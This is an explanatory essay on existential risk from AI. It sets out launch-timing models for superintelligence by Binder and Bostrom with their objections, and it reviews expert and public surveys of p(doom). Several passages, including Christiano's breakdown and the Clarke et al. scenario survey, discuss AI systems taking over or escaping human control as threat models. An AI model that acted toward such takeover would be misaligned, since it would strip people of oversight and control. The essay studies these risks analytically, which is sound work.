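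Ord uses the term existential security for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. A constant risk of 0.1% per century may not be low enough, since humanity would have a 63% chance of going extinct within a thousand centuries. To have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, humanity would have to keep reducing the risk. If the risk started at 20% and halved every century, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

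Thorstad doubts that anything will make the world so safe so soon. Pessimists attribute the high risk to destructive new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Some hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, but going from 20% to 0.1% requires a 200-fold reduction in risk. If countries that each contain at least 5% of the world's people acted as one, their government would care about at most twenty times as many people as each country's government did before. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, and the total existential risk this century at one in six.

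Thorstad thinks the best argument for a time of perils comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. But in the model, consumption causes the danger, whereas pessimists worry mostly about technology. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. And each country would like the others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

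### Would AI end the danger?

Superintelligence is the most obvious reason to expect a sharp fall in risk, but Thorstad sets it aside as too difficult to settle in one paper. He does describe the basic argument that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. A superintelligence that shared our values could also help countries avoid war, detect new bioweapons and find safer ways to develop technology. If it could keep a stable civilisation going indefinitely, a single success might protect humanity for good.

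However, AI would have to reduce the other risks as well as its own. AI accounts for about ten percentage points of Ord's one-in-six risk, which leaves around 7% for everything else. If we built superintelligence safely but the other dangers stayed at 7% in every later century, the future after this century would be worth only about 13v. Superintelligence might also invent weapons that we can't yet imagine, and rival AI systems might use them. A single world authority could prevent this, but if it had bad values, those values would be permanent because it could prevent every challenge. Surviving this century would then be worth much less than 200v, because each later century would be worth much less than v.

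In a forum discussion of Thorstad's argument, one participant replied that people don't need to be confident that the danger will pass. If there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, removing this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v = 20.9v on average. Thorstad responded that even a small probability needs an argument to support it. That is reasonable, but AI provides an uncertain one, which his objections to the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space travel don't refute. Those objections suggest that the case for an enormous payoff from survival depends heavily on how AI affects all the other risks.

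### State risk and transition risk

The same participant thought that risk per century was the wrong measure for AI, and compared building AI to raising a sail. Suppose sailors have a 50% chance of falling overboard while they raise the sail, and are safe before and after. If nobody knows when they will try, the risk appears to be spread over many centuries, although they only have to take it once. Another participant pointed out that nuclear weapons don't work like this, because the danger remained after people invented them.

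Nuclear weapons pose a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable. Building superintelligence poses a transition risk, which people take once to get from one state to another. The transition may get safer as researchers learn more, but if superintelligence would protect humanity from other disasters, waiting to build it also leaves more time in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy us.

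Binder published a simple rule for this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises in his review of earlier work. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard, the yearly risk of disaster from other causes. "Safety" here means the probability that the launch succeeds. If the background hazard is h per year and an AI launched at time t has a probability p(t) of destroying humanity, waiting improves the overall chance of survival as long as

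$$\frac{-p'(t)}{1-p(t)} > h$$

Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% per year, and the risk from launching AI is 10% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, a relative improvement of about 1.1%. This is more than the 0.1% background hazard, so waiting is worthwhile. After about 22 years, the AI risk would be down to about 1%, and waiting another year would improve the chance of a safe launch by only about 0.1%. We would launch then, because the gain from waiting would no longer exceed the hazard.

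Binder also noticed that a government worried about its own survival would accept more risk. If it faced a 1% chance of destruction each year, under the rule it would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%. Sharing a safety technique that reduced the risk from 12% to 8% could therefore be harmful, because the government would then launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%.

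The rule also implies that if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, we should eventually launch the AI, no matter how dangerous it is, because otherwise something else is certain to kill us.

### Delay on the impersonal view

In 2003, Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans. He still concluded that safety matters more than developing technology quickly. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of the time available. By his reasoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

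Bostrom noted in the same essay that, on a person-affecting view, people would have to weigh the risk of an existential catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrived, but he left that calculation for later.

### Delay for people alive today

In 2026 he did the calculation for superintelligence, counting only people who already exist. Bostrom assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live. If the AI does what its makers hope, it cures ageing, and everyone's chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% per year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching if

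(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching raises life expectancy whenever the risk x is below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient who will soon die of heart disease and can choose a dangerous operation. The threshold is much lower if AI does less for medicine. If a successful launch would extend life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

But people can also launch later, when it is safer. Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the risk of losing the long future from 10% to 9%. On the impersonal view, by Bostrom's 2003 estimate, that one percentage point is worth at least a million times more than the ten years lost.

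In the 2026 model, someone who launches now has 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years of life. With 2.5% mortality per year, 22% of people die during a ten-year delay. They and the survivors live an average of 8.8 years in that decade, and the 78% who are left have a 91% chance of another 1,400 years:

8.8 + 0.779 × 0.91 × 1,400 ≈ 1,000

| | Launch now, 10% risk | Wait ten years, 9% risk |
|---|---|---|
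| Chance of reaching the long future, no other dangers | 90% | 91% |
| The same with other dangers at 0.1% a year | 90% | 90.1% |
| Expected years of life for people alive now | 1,260 | 1,000 |

The impersonal view favours waiting and the person-affecting model favours launching, even though both use the same estimate of how dangerous the AI is. But the impersonal case for waiting fails if other dangers have more than about a 0.11% chance of destroying humanity each year, because the delay would then add more risk than it removed.

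The person-affecting result depends on mortality, and the model's death rate seems too high. Bostrom chose 2.5% a year because that rate, held constant, gives an average of 40 remaining years of life, but actual death rates are low for the young and high for the old. He says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. If only 8% of people died during the ten-year delay, waiting would give about 1,180 expected years, which is still less than 1,260, but the gap is much smaller. A delay that reduced the risk from 10% to less than about 3% would then be worthwhile, whereas with 2.5% mortality even a delay that eliminated the risk would not be.

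People of different ages should also disagree about when to launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, so waiting would give them about 1,275 expected years of life, slightly more than launching now. Someone aged 80 could easily die before the launch. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should generally want superintelligence sooner. A society that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch earlier than one that weights everyone equally.

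### Safety progress, discounting and pauses

In the basic timing model, people launch when the risk has fallen to a level that depends on how quickly researchers are reducing it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they wait about nine years and launch at a risk of about 19%. If it falls by 90% a year, they wait less than two years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it falls by 1% a year, they launch immediately, because too many people would die while they waited for a small reduction in risk. The results resemble Binder's rule, but the hazard here is the chance that a person dies, which is much higher than the chance that humanity goes extinct.

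Some people would also care less about a year of life in the distant future than about one that comes soon. Economists call this pure time preference and represent it with a discount rate. With a rate of 3% per year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years of life now, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. This has a dramatic effect on the choice between launching now and never launching, because the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. The effect on timing depends on how much better life would be after a successful launch. For an AI whose risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's assumptions give these waiting times:

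| | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Life after launch as good as before | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |

Someone who discounts the future has a reason to wait, to avoid an early death, but also a reason to hurry, so that the better life starts soon. Bostrom thinks discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is high, but his model has exceptions. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, and life after launch is no better than before, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

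Bostrom also considers diminishing returns to long life. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, so 1,400 more years may be worth less than 35 times as much as 40 more years. In his model, this makes people somewhat more cautious but doesn't overturn the general result.

A more detailed version separates the time it takes to develop artificial general intelligence from any pause before people deploy it widely. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, since researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because the best pause at that stage usually lasts months or a few years, and in some cases it is worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner.

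He then lets researchers test the system as they make it safer. A dangerous system is more likely to fail the tests, so they launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it doesn't. This improves expected outcomes, but only if the people in charge act on the results.

If medicine improved without superintelligence, people could accept a longer wait for it. Suppose we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Bostrom calculates that a 50-year delay would then expose us to no more risk of death than a ten-year delay would at today's death rates.

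Bostrom acknowledges that the model ignores future generations, the welfare of digital minds and various stranger considerations. It also assumes that a decision-maker can choose the launch date. In practice, a pause might drive research into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly once it ended. Bostrom therefore says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

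### Objections to the 2026 model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström calls this restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". If critics object to the recommendations, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this calculation first and leaving the impersonal one for later, since politicians might use the paper to justify rushing ahead. This criticism seems partly fair, because Bostrom's paper carefully avoids recommending a policy but ends with a slogan that sounds like one. However, the slogan includes a pause, so it isn't quite "full speed ahead".

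In the forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one overall. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view, or one voice among several in a "moral parliament", and he considered it useful to study each part separately. When a critic compared the view to a sociopath's, he replied that governments also give very little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. He added that his earlier papers on existential risk were even further from how governments make decisions, and asked whether they deserved the same criticism.

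The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct. One participant tested this by changing the original model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the worked example, even this modest concern for the future would justify waiting about four and a half years, whereas under the original model it is best to launch immediately.

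Häggström also objects that the model counts years of healthy life and ignores most of what people want. People may want their children to grow up, or want to live in a world they understand. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may favour a delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This doesn't address concern for grandchildren not yet born, whom the model excludes.

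The model also leaves out consent. Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that the process deciding the outcome will probably not be ideal or fully legitimate, and that it is more useful to ask how people might influence it. That may be realistic, but it doesn't show that a company is entitled to take the risk on everyone's behalf. Patients normally decide for themselves whether to have dangerous surgery, and many people in this example would refuse it.

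Another reader noticed that the model allows a trade that most people would find monstrous. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. The average remaining life is then 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, more than the 40 years people have now, so launching is the better choice under the simple model. The average would be the same if everyone faced a 97% risk together, so the model gives a shared gamble the same value as sacrificing most people for the benefit of a few.

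The model also treats death as the worst outcome, though AI could do worse than kill people. One reader worried that powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose a launch had a 10% chance of killing everyone, an 85% chance of success and a 5% chance of giving people 1,400 years that were ten times as bad as ordinary life is good. The expected value would be 0.85 × 1,400 − 0.05 × 14,000 = 490 good years, compared with 1,260 when death was the only danger. That is still more than the 40 years expected without a launch, but if the bad years were 17 times as bad as ordinary life is good, never launching would be better.

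Several readers suggested other ways to live longer, such as cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, or ordinary research into ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress in either could justify a longer delay. He thought that freezing might already preserve people well enough but that few would choose it, and that research into ageing had been slow. Another reader called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary and said that a million years would make the model recommend an immediate launch in nearly every case. This isn't true of the basic timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, replacing 1,400 years with a million shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because a longer life makes it more valuable both to survive until the launch and to make the launch safe.

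### Delays that only postpone a catastrophe

All these models assume that waiting makes AI safer, but a delay might only postpone the same catastrophe. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the value of humanity over time as a curve, with the area under it as the value of the whole future. Whether a delay increases that area depends on what determines where the curve ends.

Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) argues that the value of speeding up technology depends on what will end humanity, and the same reasoning works in reverse for slowing it down. If something outside our control will end humanity on a fixed date, stopping progress for a year means people spend an extra year at today's standard of living and lose a year at the higher standard they would have reached by the end. If instead a technology inevitably leads to extinction soon after people discover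 it, discovering it a year later delays extinction by a year, and humanity gains a year of life. Ord thinks we know too little about how humanity will end to say whether faster progress is good or bad overall.

If superintelligence is certain to kill everyone whenever it is built, a treaty that only delays it by a century adds about v, the value of one more century, on the impersonal view. That is worth having, but it is very little compared with the 1,000v humanity could expect if it survived the danger and the later risk fell to 0.1% per century. For people alive now, however, the treaty is nearly as good as preventing superintelligence permanently. With mortality of 2.5% a year, they would live an average of 37 more years under the treaty, compared with 40 if superintelligence never arrived.

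The treaty would save most people alive when it was signed from being killed by AI, but the catastrophe would then kill people born later. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that since our species will end at some point, the main reasons to delay its extinction will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. If so, the people alive when the treaty ran out would have the same kind of reasons to want another century.

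## Surveys and experiments: what experts and the public count as catastrophe

The models of delay need a probability that AI will destroy humanity, and so far the only way to get one is to ask people. Their answers depend a great deal on the question. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, noticed that people kept asking him for the probability of "a really bad outcome from AI" and meaning different things by it. He answered several versions in one place:

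- 15% that AI systems built by humans will take over
- 22% that any AI systems will, including ones that earlier AI systems build
- 20% that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete
- 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years

These add up to 103%, but the events overlap. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, a forum post, collects diagrams of his estimates along with the smaller numbers behind them. Separating the outcomes gives this breakdown:

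| What happens | Probability | AI takeover | Most humans die | Future irreversibly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive the decade | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die for another reason, such as war or terrorism | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | No | No | Yes |
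| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
| Total for each event | | 22% | 20% | 46% |

More than half of the 46% comes from futures in which most people are still alive ten years later. The 20% is Christiano's probability that more than half of humans die, not that humanity goes extinct. He could have given his p(doom) as 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what he counted as doom. One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90%, had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than 50%, and found that they disagreed less than it had seemed.

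Christiano warned readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another, often without having learned anything new, so the difference between his 20% and his 22% means nothing. Only the 15% was closely related to his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. The overlap between the events is more reliable than the numbers. On his definitions, a takeover is one way of ruining the future, so it can't be more likely than a ruined future.

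Christiano's estimates also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody made any effort, he would put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50% instead of 15%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, since companies want their products to work. Another participant in the discussion put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if governments' and companies' precautions were inadequate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because precautions can exist and still be inadequate.

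People can also give similar odds of extinction but very different odds of doom. A later commenter gave a p(doom) of 60% and a 10% chance of extinction by 2050. The commenter reported that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050.

### How estimates lose their conditions

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his estimate next to two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If each risk is spread evenly over its period,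 Williams's figure is about 33% a year and Hubinger's is at least 1%, but some of that gap may come from Williams's assumption.

The period can change as people repeat the claim. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary at the top of the article gives it as "this decade". A few days later, Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) described the claim as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036, so the deadline had become about six years earlier.

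The same month, Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). This sounds more urgent than his 2023 estimates, but he gave no number, and the loss of control he describes could happen without anyone dying, so the statement doesn't show how far his 20% or 46% estimate has moved.

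### Surveys of safety researchers

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Both questions asked for the probability that the future would turn out "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was too little technical safety research. In the second, it was that AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first and 30% for the second. The second question also covers cases where the research existed but somebody failed to use it, or where no realistic amount of research would have helped.

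Bensinger's wording is close to the philosophical definitions of existential catastrophe, and it has the same problem with thresholds. When a reader asked how large a loss "drastically less" meant, Bensinger answered that losing 10% of humanity's potential would qualify. Others pointed out that Ord's definition requires losing most of it. Bensinger had left the phrase vague because he didn't want respondents to dwell on the threshold when many AI disasters would destroy nearly everything. One reader said that setting the threshold at 5% or 90% made no difference to their own forecast.

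The vagueness is harmless if most respondents think this way, but that assumes there are few futures in the middle, which people dispute when they argue over maxipok. Another reader suggested testing this by asking separately about losses of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. Nearly identical answers would show that safety researchers expect AI to go either very well or very badly. Bensinger agreed that he would probably use a number if he ran the survey again.

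In the same year, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed a similar group of 135 researchers, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios: a superintelligence that seizes power, many AI systems that gradually acquire influence, a world that pursues easily measured goals until humans can no longer correct it, a war that AI makes worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else. No scenario came out far ahead of the others, and respondents disagreed widely about which were likely. Two researchers who agree on the total risk could therefore want to fund quite different work. Both surveys went to people who had chosen to work on AI risk, so they are better evidence of what this group fears than of how large the danger is.

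### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveys a much broader group: everyone who recently published at certain leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 editions. In 2023 they invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. They randomly gave each participant one of three questions about extinction. They also asked nearly everyone to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst of these was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

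| Outcome in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

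The answers in the first two rows are inconsistent. If humans can't control an advanced AI and it kills everyone, then an AI advance has caused human extinction, so the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. But its median was twice as high, both in 2023 and in the much smaller 2022 survey. Respondents were assigned to groups at random, and the gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Perhaps mentioning loss of control gave people a specific story to imagine, which seemed more likely than the general category that contains it.

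Adding a limit of 100 years made little difference. The mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4% and the median didn't change. Either these researchers expect almost all the danger to come within a century, or they don't adjust their answers much to the time period. The lower mean in the last row may come from the question format, because people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must leave room for the good ones.

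All three direct questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so a headline that gives the result as the chance of extinction is wrong. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team wanted to include everything that would effectively be the end of humanity. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and thinks it may be a small part, since some participants wrote in other dangers. The comfortable future under AI rule would probably count for some respondents and not for others, depending on whether they thought comfortable people could be severely disempowered.

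AI Impacts has fairly good evidence against the common criticism that worried researchers were more likely to take part in its survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, participants were paid, and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Only about a tenth said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median was still 5%. Smaller biases are still possible, because about 85% of those invited never took part.

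AI Impacts collected its newest results in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers and the response rate was 10%. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

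Few researchers had to change their minds for the median to double. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023, 47% of those asked the general question had already said 10% or more. Once that share passes half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. The slower rise in the mean better reflects how much opinion moved. The results were also more than eighteen months old when they were published, and they probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

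In the same survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with less than half for powerful AI systems with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. These answers don't contradict the medians, since someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about things that are already happening. But anyone who compared dangers by expected deaths, multiplying 10% by eight billion, would have trouble ranking false information higher. Many respondents either don't weigh dangers that way or don't fully believe the number they gave.

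Their estimates don't determine how fast they want AI to progress, either. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now and 34% chose slower.

### Forecasters and their definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tries to define outcomes that a neutral observer could check. For its 2022 tournament, it recruited experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 humans left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years.

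These checkable definitions leave out some ways humanity could lose its future. If AI took permanent control of the world but left eight billion people alive, neither event would have happened. The same is true of a permanent dictatorship that never carried out a massacre. A forecaster who was certain of one of these outcomes could still correctly answer 0% to both questions.

The table compares medians from surveys with different definitions of failure.

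| Who answered | What counted | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, Bensinger's second question | Future drastically less valuable because AI doesn't do what its deployers intend | No limit | 30% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| AI experts, FRI tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
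| Superforecasters, FRI tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, FRI tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |

The superforecasters' median is more than five times as high for catastrophe as for extinction. But the AI experts gave extinction eight times the probability that the superforecasters did, and both groups used the same definition, so that gap is a real disagreement. It might come from the experts' knowledge of AI, from the superforecasters' habit of distrusting dramatic predictions, or from the kind of person who decides to study AI. The AI experts' number is also quite uncertain, as Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%.

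"Catastrophic" can also mean something far milder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in each round. The 272 experts judged that, if business continued as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. FRI's threshold is about 800 times as many deaths, and a large cyberattack could meet the study's financial threshold without killing anybody. So these experts could still agree completely with the superforecasters about extinction.

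### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

For its 2024 study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI paid eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics to discuss it for eight weeks. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. At the end, the worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved far towards the other, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments doesn't fully explain their disagreement.

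The gap narrowed sharply when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including large falls in human population or wellbeing. The sceptics' median rose to about 30% and the worried group's to about 40%, so the ratio between them fell from more than 160 to less than 1.5. Many of the sceptics apparently expected the world to change more slowly than the worried group did, but did not think AI was safe in the long run.

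The second question covered a longer period and used a wider definition of harm. Either change could raise the estimates, so we can't tell how much each contributed. To separate them, FRI would have to ask about extinction alone over a thousand years and about the broader outcomes by 2100. The sample is also tiny. But even this small study makes it doubtful that a sceptic's low p(doom) for this century implies a low estimate for humanity's whole future. That matters a great deal to anyone who uses these numbers in a model that compares periods.

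FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that regularly answers new questions. In late spring 2026, FRI again asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* summary of this work, in Greek, concludes that AI will probably not kill us all, but that the odds are still worrying. Keeping the 10% threshold lets readers compare answers over time, but it still leaves out every bad future in which people survive.

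Reporting such forecasts correctly can be difficult even for the people who collect them. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum announcement, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter objected that this probably misreported the result, because the panel had been predicting what share of its own members would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. If everyone were sure that 23% of the panel would say progress was rapid, the average answer would be 23%, but the chance that most of the panel would say so would be zero.

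### The same question in another format

The largest effect of wording appeared in an experiment that FRI ran with college graduates. Some of them first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages, a difference that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

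AI Impacts disputes the idea that people who say 5% just mean "very unlikely". It argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and thinks they have to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and that many researchers enter 10% or 50%, which nobody would use for a tiny chance. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, and that as far as Grace knows, nobody else has found such a large effect. These are good reasons not to divide the researchers' answers by a million, but they don't show that 5% is the right order of magnitude. Comparing the risk to lightning strikes may mislead people as much as asking them to fill in a blank box with a percentage.

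AI researchers are also sensitive to wording on less frightening subjects. In the newest AI Impacts survey, they gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the researchers' knowledge of AI can't easily explain the 56-year gap.

Who answers the question can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a version of the general AI Impacts question before the event began, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. People who attend an event about existential risk from AI are likely to be worried about it already. The question also included an added remark about "unimpeded" development, the audience chose from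 ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years. All of these differences could have raised the estimate, so the comparison can't show that the public is three times as worried as researchers.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Asking for a probability assumes that people already know which outcome they want to avoid. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied that directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and a group of British students. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes:

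- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe kills everyone.

Nearly everybody can rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. With today's population, the step from the first to the second means about 6.4 billion deaths. The step from the second to the third means another 1.6 billion deaths and prevents every later generation from existing. On the impersonal view the second step is far worse, but fewer than a quarter of the participants who read the plain version agreed.

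Schubert and colleagues then gave other participants different versions:

- When the victims were zebras instead of humans, close to half judged the extinction of the species to be uniquely bad.
- The proportion was similar when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, so that humanity would slowly die out or recover without anyone dying early.
- It also rose to around half when the text reminded people of the long-term consequences, which were that humanity would recover after the smaller catastrophe and never return after the larger one.
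- When the text added that humanity would otherwise go on to have a very long and much better future, about three quarters judged extinction uniquely bad.

These changes suggest why so few people chose extinction in the plain version. Sterilisation removes the violent deaths, so part of the explanation seems to be that people were focusing on the immediate victims. The zebra version supports this, because few of us feel for each dying zebra as we would for a person, so it is easier to think about the species. The promise of a wonderful future had the largest effect, which indicates that many people didn't expect the future to be especially good or hadn't thought about it. On this evidence, much of the disagreement is about facts. Someone can accept that future people matter and still deny that extinction is uniquely bad, because they expect humanity's future to be short or miserable.

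The experiment can't establish which version brings out people's real values. The reminder arguably corrects an oversight, since the loss of later generations is part of what extinction means. But promising a utopia may bias the answers, because nobody can promise one in reality. Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people devoted to reducing existential risk, and most of them called extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. Anyone who talks about "saving the world" among such colleagues is likely to overestimate how many outsiders mean the same thing by it.

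### Extinction compared with other problems

*How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, by Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China. Participants saw preventing extinction as a global priority that deserved far more resources than it gets, but as only one of several important problems. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. People said the chance would have to be about 30% before preventing it became the highest priority.

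A 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Few other problems come close, so participants were not ranking problems by expected deaths. Perhaps they thought extinction was hard to prevent, or that a society has duties to people who are suffering now, whatever might happen later. Arguments for giving extinction more weight did little to change their ranking, whereas in the 2019 experiment a few added sentences greatly changed how people judged the outcome. Persuading people that extinction is uniquely bad may not be enough to make them rank it first.

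Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in three experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read about existential risks from AI became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. This is fairly strong evidence against the distraction theory, at least for the public and shortly after reading an article. The experiments don't show whether money or political attention moves from one cause to the other.

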